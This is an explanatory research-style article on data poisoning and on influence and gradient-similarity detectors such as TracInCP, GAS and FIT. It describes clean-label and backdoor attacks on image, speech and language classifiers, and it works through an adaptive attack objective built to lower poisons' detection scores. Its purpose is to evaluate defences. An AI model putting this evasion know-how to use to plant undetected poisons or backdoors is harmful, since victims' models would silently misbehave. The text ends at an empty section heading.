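# Adaptive data poisoning against influence-based and gradient-similarity detection

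## Data poisoning, data attribution and attackers who know the defence

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves in a way the attacker has chosen. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a trained model does. Defenders can therefore use it to look for poisons. Given a suspicious prediction, they score every training example for its contribution to that prediction, delete the highest-scoring examples, and retrain the model.

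Influence-based detection can work very well against attackers who ignore it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, described a detector that often found every poison in the training set and flagged no clean example. But most of their experiments used attacks that other researchers had designed without this detector in mind. An attacker who knows how the detector computes its scores can try to design poisons that score low. Success against naive poisons (those made without regard to the detector) is therefore poor evidence that it would find poisons designed to evade it.

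### How a few examples can change a prediction

A neural network computes its output from the input and a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets these numbers by gradient descent. For each example in a small batch, a loss function measures how far the model's output is from the example's label. The gradient of that loss gives the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest. The training program moves the parameters a small step the opposite way, then repeats with the next batch, often many thousands of times. An example affects the model only through these gradients. Poisoning exploits the fact that a small step that lowers the loss on one example also tends to lower it on any input whose gradient points in a similar direction.

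A poison is a training example that the attacker has added or altered, and the target is the test input whose prediction the attacker wants to change. In one attack that Hammoudeh and Lowd tested on small photographs, the attacker wants the model to classify a particular picture of a dog as a bird. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of 50 bird pictures so that their representations inside the model surround the dog's. Training on these pictures then leads the model to classify everything in that region, including the dog, as a bird. The 50 poisons made up 0.2% of 25,000 training images, and the attack succeeded in about 78% of trials across several pairs of classes. The altered pictures still look like birds and are still labelled "bird", so a person who checks the labels finds nothing to correct. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning.

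The attack also works on text. In another experiment, the model classified sentences as positive or negative in sentiment. Fifty poisoned sentences (0.07% of the data) among more than 67,000 clean ones changed the classification of the chosen target about 98% of the time.

In both cases the attacker does not alter the target itself. A backdoor also needs a change at test time, because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea in deep networks to a demonstration with digital stickers on pictures of stop signs. A model with such a backdoor reads ordinary signs correctly but misreads those with the sticker. In text, the trigger can be an inserted word or something less visible, such as a change of syntax.

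An attacker may be able to poison a training set without breaking into any system. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that dataset makers accept data from outsiders, so an attacker can leave material on the web for data-collecting bots to pick up, or send it directly to a service that learns from its users, such as a spam filter.

### Influence, and why nobody measures it directly

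The idea behind attribution is a counterfactual. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a model's prediction would change if one training example had not been there. For a training example z and a target, this gives a definition:

influence of z = (loss on the target after training without z) − (loss on the target after training with z)

When the defender computes the loss against the model's predicted label for the target, a positive influence score means that z pushed the model towards that prediction. An effective poison should therefore have positive influence on its target.

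Measuring this influence for every example would mean training one extra model per example, which for the sentiment dataset is over 67,000 training runs to explain a single prediction. The results would still be unstable, because the random seed, which sets details such as batch order, can change an example's influence considerably. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that for neural networks the exact computation can be NP-complete in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently in general. In practice, detectors use estimates, most of which compare the gradients of training examples with the gradient of the target.

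Besides requiring a lot of computation, the definition misses group effects, which matter a good deal for poisoning. Deleting one of the 50 altered birds leaves 49, so the model may well still classify the dog as a bird. The survey reports that related examples often act as a group whose total effect far exceeds the sum of the individual effects. An example can therefore have little influence by this definition and still belong to a set that decides the prediction.

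### What the attacker controls and knows

A claim that a defence works means little unless researchers specify which attackers it works against. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model that states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The attacker wants to change the model's prediction on the target while keeping its accuracy on everything else roughly the same, since a visible drop would alert the victim. The attacker controls a small share of the training data but not the training run. (Fendley and colleagues use the term "model poisoning" when the attacker also controls training and so can do far more.) The case for using attribution to detect poisons depends largely on the limit on their number. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that a few examples can overturn a prediction only if they are unusually influential, and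 an anomaly detector can find unusual examples. They concede that this reasoning fails if poisons make up about 10% of the data, because they are then too common to count as outliers. It also fails if the attacker can change the prediction with poisons that look no more influential than clean examples. They say that whether an attacker can do this is an empirical question.

Threat models usually assume that the attacker knows a lot. Hammoudeh and Lowd let the attacker know any pre-trained starting parameters and, where the attack can use them, the training settings and the clean data. An adaptive attacker, who designs the poisons to pass a known defence, should also be assumed to know the detector. Carlini and colleagues justify this by Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that says to assume the enemy knows the system and to rely only on secrets that are easy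 to replace and impossible to extract. The random seed of the training run seems to be such a secret. The victim can draw it after the attacker has handed over the poisons, so the attacker can only build poisons that work on average over many possible runs. Attackers usually do this by training surrogate models, which stand in for the victim's, and tuning the poisons on those.

Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows, and they sometimes use the same label for different assumptions. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish a zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of the detector, a limited-knowledge attacker, who knows which detector is in use and how it was trained but does not have the trained detector, and a perfect-knowledge attacker, who has its parameters. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*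 (2026) also uses the term limited knowledge, but its attacker knows the model and the training data and has no information about the defence. Such an attacker can only try to be inconspicuous in general. This kind of attack can expose a weak defence, but it does not test how the defence performs against an attacker who targets its score.

### What counts as a fair test

The standard for such tests comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters after training to make the model misclassify them. Carlini and Wagner took ten published methods for detecting such inputs and evaded all of them. On images of handwritten digits, one detector network caught 98% of the inputs from a strong attack that was not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into one function and ran the attack on that. The attack succeeded every time,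 and the altered digits were only about 10% further from the originals than before. They also found that the most obvious way to write the attacker's objective often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of that defence, and limited only by the threat model. They used such attacks to circumvent seven of nine defences from a single conference. Two years later, nearly every new defence came with some form of adaptive test, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke all thirteen they tried. Many of the original tests had reused an attack built for an earlier defence. Others had optimised a quantity that did not track success, so an attack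 could reach the best possible value and still fail to fool the model. More recently, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed twelve recent defences for language models, and they count backdoor and poisoning defences among the fields with a similar record.

A test of a poisoning detector must use an attack that targets the quantity the detector computes, such as an influence score or gradient similarity. The attack must also be tuned by someone who wants it to succeed, but the people running the test are usually the people who built the defence, and they have a reason to want it to fail. Carlini and colleagues ask them to try as hard as they can to break their own defence. Even if they do and fail, the result is evidence of robustness rather than proof, because robustness is a claim about all attacks and a test covers only a few.

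Poisons that evade detection must also still work. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), an audit for poisoned language models, shows how evasion results alone can mislead. Its detector looks for recurring strings that are absent from the original model's responses, and the adaptive attacker tries to remove them. Five of twelve poisoned models passed the detector, but the evasion lowered the attack's success in all twelve. Only two attacks still counted as successful, and the detector caught both. Four of the twelve had started from attacks that were already failing. The test is also limited because the researchers chose the attack variants before fixing the detector's final rule, so their attacker did not know the finished defence. They acknowledge that an attacker who did could hide the biased content further.

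Poisoning research was late to adopt adaptive testing. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) observed that researchers had applied it less rigorously to data poisoning than to adversarial examples, and practice remains uneven. *SAGE* (2026) describes a filter that compares training examples with poisons the defender has already confirmed. The paper discusses how an attacker might make poisons less similar to the confirmed ones, but leaves testing this to future work.

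*TraceGuard* (2026) states the question behind all these tests: which properties of a poison can an attacker not suppress without substantially weakening the attack? Gradient similarity looks like a good candidate. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack, Witches' Brew, that works by aligning the poisons' gradients with that of the attacker's goal, and Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that any successful poisons must align with the target at some point in training. Their argument seems right for the poisons as a group but weaker for any single poison, since many slightly aligned updates can add up to the same effect, and a detector that ranks examples one by one may overlook each of them.

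### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a training set of 10,000 examples contains five poisons, and a detector that ranks the examples from most to least suspicious places the poisons at ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 50. If the defender deletes the top eight examples, they remove four poisons and four clean examples. Recall, the share of poisons deleted, is 80%, and precision, the share of deletions that were poisons, is 50%. Deleting more examples can raise recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes this trade-off over all possible cutoffs. A standard way to estimate it is to average the precision at each poison's rank: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.0005, the share of poisons in the data.

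If an adaptive attacker pushes the same poisons down to ranks 10, 20, 40, 80 and 500, AUPRC falls to 0.067, a tenth of its previous value. A more familiar measure, the chance that a randomly chosen poison ranks above a randomly chosen clean example, falls only from 99.9% to 98.7%. Hammoudeh and Lowd report AUPRC because, when poisons are this rare, the more familiar measure can look excellent even if nearly all the suspects are clean.

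The attack success rate measures how well the poisoning works. For a backdoor, it is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For attacks on single targets, it is the share of attempts that work, so an attacker who tries 20 targets and changes the prediction on 16 has a rate of 80%. If poisons that the detector ranks as less suspicious still change 15 of the 20, the detector has a serious problem. If they change only three, hiding the poisons has removed most of the attack's effect.

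The most useful measure of a defence is the attack success rate after it has run, because neither a ranking nor a deletion count is enough to determine whether the attack still works. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore (2026)*, a study of models that summarise text, spreading the poisons evenly across the range of influence scores cut a filter's recall from 90.4% to 73.8%. The filter therefore missed about 26 poisons in a hundred instead of about 10, but recall doesn't show whether 26 are enough for the attack to succeed. Hammoudeh and Lowd's results on the bird pictures show that an attack can fail even when many poisons remain. Their method removed only 65% of the poisons, yet the attack's success on the target fell from 78% to zero, because the method keeps deleting and retraining until the target's prediction changes. It guarantees this change only for targets that the defender has selected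 for analysis.

### Ways past a detector

An attacker who knows the detector can include the detector's influence score in the optimization objective and search for poisons that change the model's prediction on the target while each scores low. The attacker can instead spread the effect over many examples, each too weak to stand out. A third option is to shape the poisons so that they produce internal activations similar to those of clean data, so a detector that relies on poisons forming a separate cluster misses them.

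## How influence and gradient-similarity detectors score training examples

Detectors that compare a training example's gradient with the target's differ in how they weight the comparison and which stages of training they cover. These choices can make a detector miss poisons even when the attacker has not tried to hide them.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang estimate the effect of deleting a training example without retraining the model. They work out how the final parameters would shift if that example counted slightly less in the average training loss, and then how the shift would change the loss on the target. With the sign set so that an effective poison scores positive, the estimate is:

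influence of z ≈ (1/n) · g(target)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, g(z) is the gradient of the loss on training example z, and g(target) is the gradient of the loss on the target, computed with the model's predicted label. Each gradient is a list of p numbers, one per parameter. H is the Hessian, a p × p table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying g(z) by the inverse of H gives the direction and relative size of the parameter shift that z causes. The ᵀ indicates a dot product with g(target), which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results.

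The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. If z pushes the parameters in a direction that would raise the loss on many other examples, fitting those examples limits how far the parameters move, so z has little influence. The same push moves the parameters further when it would barely change the loss on the other examples.

Building and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. RoBERTa-base, the language model in the sentiment experiment, has 125 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building H by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and g(target) through a series of calculations, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They do this once per target, and scoring each training example then takes only its own gradient and one dot product.

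The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of the loss and that the loss is strictly convex, or bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results Koh and Liang got by deleting examples and retraining. Neural networks satisfy neither assumption. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out that people rarely train modern networks to even moderately precise convergence, and they propose a score that doesn't require it.

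### Adding up the training steps

TracIn scores training examples by tracking how each training step changes the loss on the target. Suppose training takes one step on example z with step size η, which changes the parameters by −η·g(z). If the step is small, the loss on the target falls by about η times the dot product of g(z) and g(target). The TracIn score of z is the sum of these estimates over every step that used z. In the ideal version, which measures each change in loss exactly, the scores of all the training examples sum to the total fall in the target's loss during training.

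That ideal version needs each step to use a single example. In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd call this unrealistic because it would make training far too slow. For ordinary batches, TracIn divides the credit for a step among the examples in the batch according to their dot products. On a small digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between TracIn's estimates of the change in loss at each step and the actual changes.

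Replaying every step is still impractical for a long training run. The practical variant, TracInCP, uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training:

TracInCP(z, target) = Σₜ ηₜ · [gₜ(z) · gₜ(target)]

The sum runs over the saved checkpoints t, ηₜ is the step size at that stage, and gₜ is a gradient computed with that checkpoint's parameters. This requires no Hessian, but it does require a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint, so the amount of computation grows with model size, dataset size and the number of checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that using only some checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Pruthi and colleagues found that estimates from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than estimates from the last checkpoint, because by the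 end the loss has flattened and the gradients are small.

TracInCP scores every example at every checkpoint, even if training had not used that example recently. This makes it less faithful to the particular run but can make it better at finding poisons. TracIn can give two identical images very different scores if one came up while the loss was high and the other after it had fallen, whereas TracInCP gives them the same score. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that this suits poison detection because the attacker also has to plan for an average over possible batch orders.

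### The low-loss penalty

Influence functions and TracInCP both use the full gradient of the training example, whose length depends on how wrong the model still is about that example. The gradient is the product of how the loss changes with the model's output and how the output changes with the parameters. For a two-class classifier with logistic loss, the size of the first factor is one minus the probability that the model gives to the example's label, so it is 0.4 when the model is 60% confident in the label and 0.001 at 99.9%. Once the model has learned an example confidently, both the gradient and the influence score are close to zero.

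Hammoudeh and Lowd named this the low-loss penalty. They proved that, for models with a single output and common loss functions, a lower loss always means a smaller first factor. This is usually but not always true with several classes.

Poisons are especially likely to get low influence scores, even if the attacker didn't design them to evade influence-based detection. They tend to share a simple pattern that the model learns quickly, and each poison helps the model fit the others. The more effective they are as a group, the less error remains on any one of them, which lowers its score.

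Suppose that late in training the model's error on a poison, meaning the first factor above, is 0.001, and that the cosine between the poison's gradient and the target's is 0.9. The cosine compares directions and ignores length. It is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A clean example has an error of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.05. If everything else that affects the gradients' lengths is set to 1, the dot products are:

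- poison: 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009
- clean example: 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

The clean example ranks first even though its gradient is almost perpendicular to the target's, and its score is more than five times the poison's. Ranking by cosine alone puts the poison first, because its cosine is 0.9 and the clean example's is 0.05.

If we add a checkpoint from early in training, when the error on both examples was 0.5 and each example's cosine was unchanged, it contributes 0.45 to the poison's score and 0.025 to the clean example's. The poison then has the higher total score. Influence functions use only the final parameters, so TracInCP can find poisons that they miss, but only if it has a checkpoint from before the model learned the poisons.

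Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this with an experiment designed to be unrealistically easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, all labelled "airplane". They chose frogs and airplanes because networks trained on those photographs alone were close to guessing when given digits. With the zeros in the training set, the networks classified every test zero as an airplane, so there was little doubt about which examples were responsible.

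For each of 30 networks, the researchers picked a random test zero and ranked the training examples with several influence methods. None of the standard methods consistently put the training zeros in the top five. Influence functions ranked frogs highest, which belong to the opposite class. The loss was generally several orders of magnitude lower on the zeros than on the photographs. TracInCP did best among the standard methods, and the methods that used only the final parameters did worst, as the worked example suggests. The researchers then rescaled every gradient to length 1, which they call renormalization. AUPRC improved for every method, by a factor of up to 25, and the top five examples were consistently zeros.

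Earlier tests of influence methods could easily have missed the problem. In a common test, which Pruthi and colleagues also used, researchers corrupt some labels and check whether the method finds them. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked examples by their influence on their own loss. TracInCP found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the ranking, while the methods they compared it with found less than half. But at any checkpoint, an example's influence on itself is the squared length of its gradient times the step size. Mislabelled examples usually have high loss and long gradients, so a method can do well on this test by giving high scores to examples with long gradients, which also makes it miss confidently learned poisons.

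Koh and Liang had found that the loss factor was necessary. When they left it out for a classifier of ones and sevens, the formula overestimated the influence of many training examples. The two findings are compatible because Koh and Liang wanted to predict the effect of deleting one example, while a defender wants to find the whole influential group. Deleting one of 150 similar zeros has a tiny effect, so a score near zero is correct for that zero even though the 150 are influential together. Renormalization probably makes the score a worse estimate of the effect of one deletion, but a better guide to which examples belong to such a group.

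### From dot products to cosines

GAS, short for gradient aggregated similarity, is TracInCP with this correction. A dot product is the length of the first gradient times the length of the second times the cosine between them. Dividing each term of TracInCP by both lengths leaves:

GAS(z, target) = Σₜ ηₜ · cos(gₜ(z), gₜ(target))

(The formula in Hammoudeh and Lowd also divides by the batch size, which does not affect the ranking.)

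Dividing by the length of z's gradient removes the penalty on confidently learned training examples, and dividing by the length of the target's gradient changes how much each checkpoint counts. The target's gradient tends to be longest early in training, when the parameters are still close to random, and at checkpoints where the model's prediction differs from its final one. These checkpoints can dominate the sum in TracInCP, whereas GAS weights every checkpoint in proportion to its step size, including those where the model already makes the attacker's prediction.

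A cosine over the whole gradient can depend mostly on a few layers. In one image backdoor attack, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the network's parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the target's gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore tested a version of GAS called GAS-L, which rescales each layer separately. It did better than GAS on some attacks and worse on others.

Using several checkpoints still helps after the correction. For a backdoor triggered by a single bright pixel, GAS had an AUPRC of 0.04 with only the initial random parameters, 0.91 with only the final ones, and 0.98 with checkpoints from the whole run. For an attack meant to make the model classify a particular bird as a dog, the AUPRC was 0.77 with only the initial parameters (which came from a pre-trained network), 0.68 with only the final ones, and 0.89 with checkpoints from the whole run. When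 poisons align with the target seems to depend on the attack. An attacker who hides the alignment only at the end of training could still be caught at earlier checkpoints.

A cosine ignores gradient length, even though longer gradients move a model further, so Hammoudeh and Lowd tested on clean data whether cosines still measure influence. They chose test images that networks sometimes misclassified, deleted the training examples that each method ranked highest, and trained 20 new networks on what remained. On average, deleting the examples that a renormalized method ranked highest caused at least as many errors as deleting those that the original method ranked highest. The cosines therefore identified groups of examples that the predictions depended on, and their advantage was not limited to poisons. The test only covered groups, and a single example with a tiny gradient throughout training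 can have a high GAS score and almost no effect.

### From a score to a defence

GAS needs a target, but a defender usually doesn't know which input the attacker chose. FIT, a framework for identifying targets, searches for that input among test inputs the defender is concerned about.

The defender first computes the GAS score of every training example for each of these test inputs. The scores for different inputs are on different scales, so FIT standardizes them:

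standardized score = (score − median) / Q

Q measures the spread of the scores. It is computed by sorting the differences between all pairs of scores, taking the one at a fixed position, and multiplying it by a constant that makes Q match the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. If the median is 0.02 and Q is 0.03, an example with a score of 0.17 has a standardized score of 5. The mean and standard deviation would be a poor choice here because poisons with extreme scores would raise both, which would make those poisons look less extreme. The median and Q are reliable as long as fewer than half of the scores are contaminated.

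FIT then uses the upper tail, meaning the highest standardized scores for each test input. An attacked input should have many training examples with unusually high scores, while an ordinary input may have one or two that closely resemble it. FIT therefore ranks the inputs by their κth-highest score, where the defender chooses κ (kappa). Hammoudeh and Lowd used 10 for three of their attacks and 2 for the clean-label attack on photographs. They found that when there are several classes, it generally helps to compare only training examples whose label matches the model's prediction.

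Once FIT picks out a likely target, the defender deletes every training example whose standardized score for that target is above a cutoff. The initial cutoff was between 2 and 4, depending on the attack. The defender retrains the model from the same initial parameters and checks the target again. If the model still predicts the attacker's label, the defender recomputes the scores with the new model, lowers the cutoff if necessary, and deletes more examples. The process stops when the prediction on the target changes.

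Scoring every training example against every test input is the slowest part. On one Nvidia K80, an old graphics card, scoring the sentiment dataset for a single sentence took 7.7 hours on average. Processing five sentences together cut this to about 2.5 hours each. For this dataset, the researchers used a quick first pass to find the most suspicious examples and ran the full calculation only on those. Methods for larger language models often compress the gradients first.

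### Results on naive poisons

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested GAS and FIT on four attacks published by other researchers. Two were the attacks on photographs and sentences described earlier, and the other two were backdoors. The first backdoor used a speech dataset with 3,000 clean recordings. Its trigger was a short burst of white noise at the start of a recording, which made the model classify a spoken digit as the next one up. The second used 10,000 photographs, 150 of them poisoned, and its trigger was one altered pixel, four altered pixels or a noise pattern over the whole image.

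Given the true target, GAS ranked the poisons well in all four cases, but its lead over the older methods varied widely. For the poisoned sentences, its AUPRC was at least 0.985 on each of eight movie reviews, while TracInCP ranged from 0.009 to 0.63 and influence functions never exceeded 0.01. The gap was smaller for the speech backdoor, where the average AUPRC over the ten digit pairs was about 0.98 for GAS, 0.70 for influence functions and 0.64 for TracInCP. The low-loss penalty can ruin a ranking, but the extent of the damage depends on the attack and the model.

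FIT also had to find the target, which it did almost perfectly for the poisoned sentences and both backdoors. The clean-label attack on photographs had one target among 451 candidates. FIT's average AUPRC there was about 0.83 with GAS, so it usually ranked the target first, but only about 0.48 with GAS-L. The choice between the two versions can therefore matter a lot.

The next table shows what happened when the defender started from a true target and ran the deletion procedure with GAS.

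| Attack | Success before defence | Poisons removed | Clean data removed | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Photograph backdoor | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Poisoned sentences | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Clean-label photographs | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

After the defence, the success rate on the analysed target was zero for all four attacks. The stopping rule guarantees this "tautologically", as Hammoudeh and Lowd put it. Random deletion would also eventually bring the rate to zero, after removing much of the dataset.

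The small amount of clean data removed is better evidence, because it shows that the procedure reached its stopping point by deleting mostly poisons. For the backdoors, cleaning the data for one target also reduced the attack's success on triggered inputs that the defender did not analyse, which the stopping rule does not guarantee. The overall success rate fell from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the photograph backdoor.

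The stopping rule also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. It checks only that the attacker's label has gone, so with more than two classes the model could switch to another wrong label. It also checks only one retrained model. In the clean-label attack, about a third of the poisons were still in the data at the end, so retraining with a different random seed might bring the attacker's prediction back.

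A worse problem arises if FIT picks an input that the model classifies correctly, because the procedure then deletes data until the prediction becomes wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed how an attacker could exploit this by taking a backdoor that makes the model classify cars as dogs and putting its trigger on test pictures of dogs. The poisons strengthened the correct prediction, so they had high influence scores. Depending on the trigger, FIT wrongly flagged such a picture as a target in 5% to 20% of cases. When it did, a faster version of the deletion procedure with GAS removed between 34% and 51% of the clean data, and test accuracy fell by 12 to 21 percentage points. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest asking a person to check the suspected target's true label first, or limiting how much data the procedure can delete without review.

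### When FIT should fail

Hammoudeh and Lowd name three conditions under which their defence may miss an attack, one of which is that there are too few poisons. If κ is 10 and the attacker uses six poisons, the tenth-highest score belongs to a clean example and the target can look ordinary. The defender can choose a smaller κ, at the risk of flagging inputs that are closely related to a few training examples. In the sentiment experiment this risk was small, since any κ from 1 to 25 gave nearly the same results. Fewer than ten poisoned sentences did not reliably change the prediction, so this weakness matters mainly for targets that are easy to influence.

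The outlier test also fails when poisons make up around 10% of the data. In a dataset with ten equally large classes, poisons that make up 10% of the data and share one label would be slightly more than half of the examples with that label. If FIT standardizes scores within that label, the median and Q would describe the poisons as much as the clean data. The GAS ranking may be more reliable than the outlier test. In an experiment with 1,000 poisons among 10,000 photographs and triggers at half their usual strength, GAS ranked even the least influential tenth of the poisons well when it was given the target.

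The defence also fails if the poisons appear no more influential on the target than clean examples do. None of the four attacks in the table was designed to achieve this. Against GAS, an attacker would need to lower the cosine between each poison and the target at the checkpoints the defender uses, while keeping the poisons' combined effect strong enough to change the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd tried to build such an attack by adding an estimate of the GAS score to the objective the attacker minimizes.

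## Poisons optimised for a low influence score

A poison works by moving the model towards the attacker's label on the target, and an influence score is supposed to measure that movement. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the poisons must actually remain influential, since otherwise the prediction on the target wouldn't change. If the score were perfect, an attacker could lower a poison's score only by making the poison less effective.

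Detectors only estimate influence, though, so an attacker can look for poisons whose real influence is higher than their scores. In 2022 Hammoudeh and Lowd tried this against their own detector, and its performance fell only slightly. But their test was small and limited memory weakened the attack, so a better-equipped attacker might do more damage.

### How a poison's effect can exceed its score

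Some influence scores are poor estimates even when no attacker is manipulating them. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which proposes a different way of using influence to find poisons, reports that state-of-the-art influence functions failed to identify poisons accurately in deep networks. Goldblum and colleagues had earlier warned that influence functions work on classical learning algorithms but poorly capture how modern networks depend on their data. An attacker can look for these errors by training surrogate models and checking both how a poison scores and whether the attack works.

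The choice of checkpoints matters too. Hammoudeh and Lowd expect that if a detector uses only the final parameters, attackers who simulate training can disguise the gradients there. For the clean-label attack on photographs, GAS used five checkpoints in each of 30 passes through the data, or 150 in all, but a defender with a much larger model may have enough compute for only a few.

Influence scores also treat each training step separately, although in a neural network one step changes the effect of later steps. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v. Its output on the target is u × v, and it predicts the attacker's label if the output is above 5. Training starts at u = 1 and v = 0. A poison raises u to 5, and then a clean example raises v to 2, so the output is 10. Without the poison, the output would have been 2, so the poison caused the model to predict the attacker's label. But v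 was 0 when the model trained on the poison, so raising u had no immediate effect on the output. At that point, the target's gradient had a cosine of 0 with the poison's gradient and 1 with the clean example's.

Scoring both examples again with the final parameters helps a little. If the poison still pushes u upwards, its cosine rises to 0.37, because v is no longer zero. The clean example's cosine is 0.93, so it still ranks first. This effect depends on the poison coming before the clean example. In ordinary training, both would come up many times in a random order that the attacker doesn't know, so it is unclear whether anyone could exploit the effect in a real network.

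The detector also scores examples one at a time, while the attack depends on all the poisons together. The attack that Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted shows how this difference can help an attacker even without many poisons.

### Surrounding the target

Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted the clean-label attack on photographs because GAS had performed worst against it and because the attacker can adjust pixels by tiny amounts. The attack on sentences gives the attacker less freedom, since it can only swap one piece of text for another.

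Zhu and colleagues published the photograph attack in 2019. The attacker alters a set of images so that the target's representation (the list of activations that goes into the network's final layer) is a weighted average of theirs. All the weighted averages of a set of points form a shape called a convex polytope, and the attack tries to put the target inside it. In two dimensions, this shape is the polygon you get by stretching a rubber band around the points.

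This works because the final layer is linear, so its score for an average of representations is the average of their scores. Suppose three poisons score 2, 3 and 4 in favour of "bird" over "dog", and a dog's representation is the average of theirs. The dog then scores 3 in favour of "bird". If training makes the model label every poison "bird", the model must also label the dog "bird".

Training can change the representations, so the target may end up outside the polytope. The attacker can't compute the final representations first and then design poisons to fit them, because changing a poison also changes the trained model. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for poisons that surround the target in several surrogate models at once, hoping they would also surround it in the victim's model.

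An attacker can lower the scores somewhat by choosing poisons whose representations average to the target's but individually point in different directions. In the final layer of a two-class model, if a poison and the target both have the attacker's label, the cosine between their gradients equals the cosine between their representations. Suppose the target's representation is (1, 0). Poisons at (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0) because their second coordinates cancel, but those coordinates also reduce each poison's cosine with the target to 0.32.

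The attacker can't lower the cosines to zero in this way. Poisons at (0, 3) and (0, −3) have cosines of zero, but they average to (0, 0) and miss the target. More generally, if the target is a weighted average of the poisons, the weighted average of their dot products with the target equals the squared length of the target's representation. The poisons must therefore keep some alignment with the target, although each can lower its cosine with a large component in another direction. The altered photographs have to stay close to the originals, which limits how far the attacker can do this. GAS also covers the other layers, where this argument doesn't apply.

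### Adding the score to the attacker's objective

Hammoudeh and Lowd's adaptive attacker searches for poisons that surround the target and also have low estimated GAS scores. The attacker minimises:

λ · G + ½ Σⱼ ‖φⱼ(t) − Σᵢ cᵢⱼ φⱼ(xᵢ)‖² / ‖φⱼ(t)‖²

The second part is the original attack, where t is the target, xᵢ is the i-th poison, and φⱼ gives an image's representation in surrogate j. The weights cᵢⱼ are non-negative and sum to 1 for each surrogate, so the inner sum is a weighted average of the poisons' representations. The expression measures how far this average is from the target's representation, relative to the length of that representation. It is zero when the poisons surround the target in every surrogate. The attacker can choose different weights for each surrogate, but must use the same poison images for all of them and can change each pixel by at most a fixed amount.

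G is the estimated GAS score of the whole set of poisons:

G = Σⱼ Σᵢ cos(gⱼ(xᵢ), gⱼ(t))

In this formula, gⱼ is a gradient computed in surrogate j, using the attacker's label for the target. λ (lambda) sets how much weight the attacker gives to a low score. At λ = 0, this is the original attack.

The surrogates are checkpoints from a model that the attacker trains with the victim's architecture, training settings, pre-trained parameters and clean data. The attacker needs these fixed checkpoints because the exact GAS score depends on how the victim's parameters change throughout training, and that changes each time the attacker adjusts the poisons. Optimising the exact score would mean working out how each pixel affects every later training step, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call intractable.

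Even with the estimate, the attack needed at least 12 times as much graphics memory as the original attack. On a card with 11.5 gigabytes, it ran out of memory when there were more than 40 poisons, while the original attack had handled 400. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore used 40 poisons instead of 50, and only four surrogate checkpoints.

They say memory use grows with the square of the number of parameters because dividing by a gradient's length makes every parameter depend on every other. If so, GAS would have some natural protection in large models.

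The attack probably doesn't need this much memory, however. The layers they list have about 6.6 million parameters in total, so a table with an entry for every pair of parameters would have about 43 trillion entries and could not have fitted on the card. To adjust the pixels, the attacker needs only the product of a table of second derivatives and a single vector, which software can compute without storing the table. Koh and Liang used the same fact to avoid building the Hessian. With newer hardware or more efficient code, an attacker could probably use more poisons and more surrogates.

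The objective is also an imperfect match for the detector. It lowers the sum of the cosines, but for this attack FIT uses the second-highest score, so two conspicuous poisons could reveal the target even if the average is low. The objective also keeps rewarding lower scores after a poison already looks like a clean example, which can weaken the attack without making the poison harder to detect. And because the surrogates were trained only on clean data, G measures how the poisons align in a model that has not yet learned them. Tramèr and colleagues found similar mismatches in tests of other defences that they later broke.

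### What evasion cost the attacker

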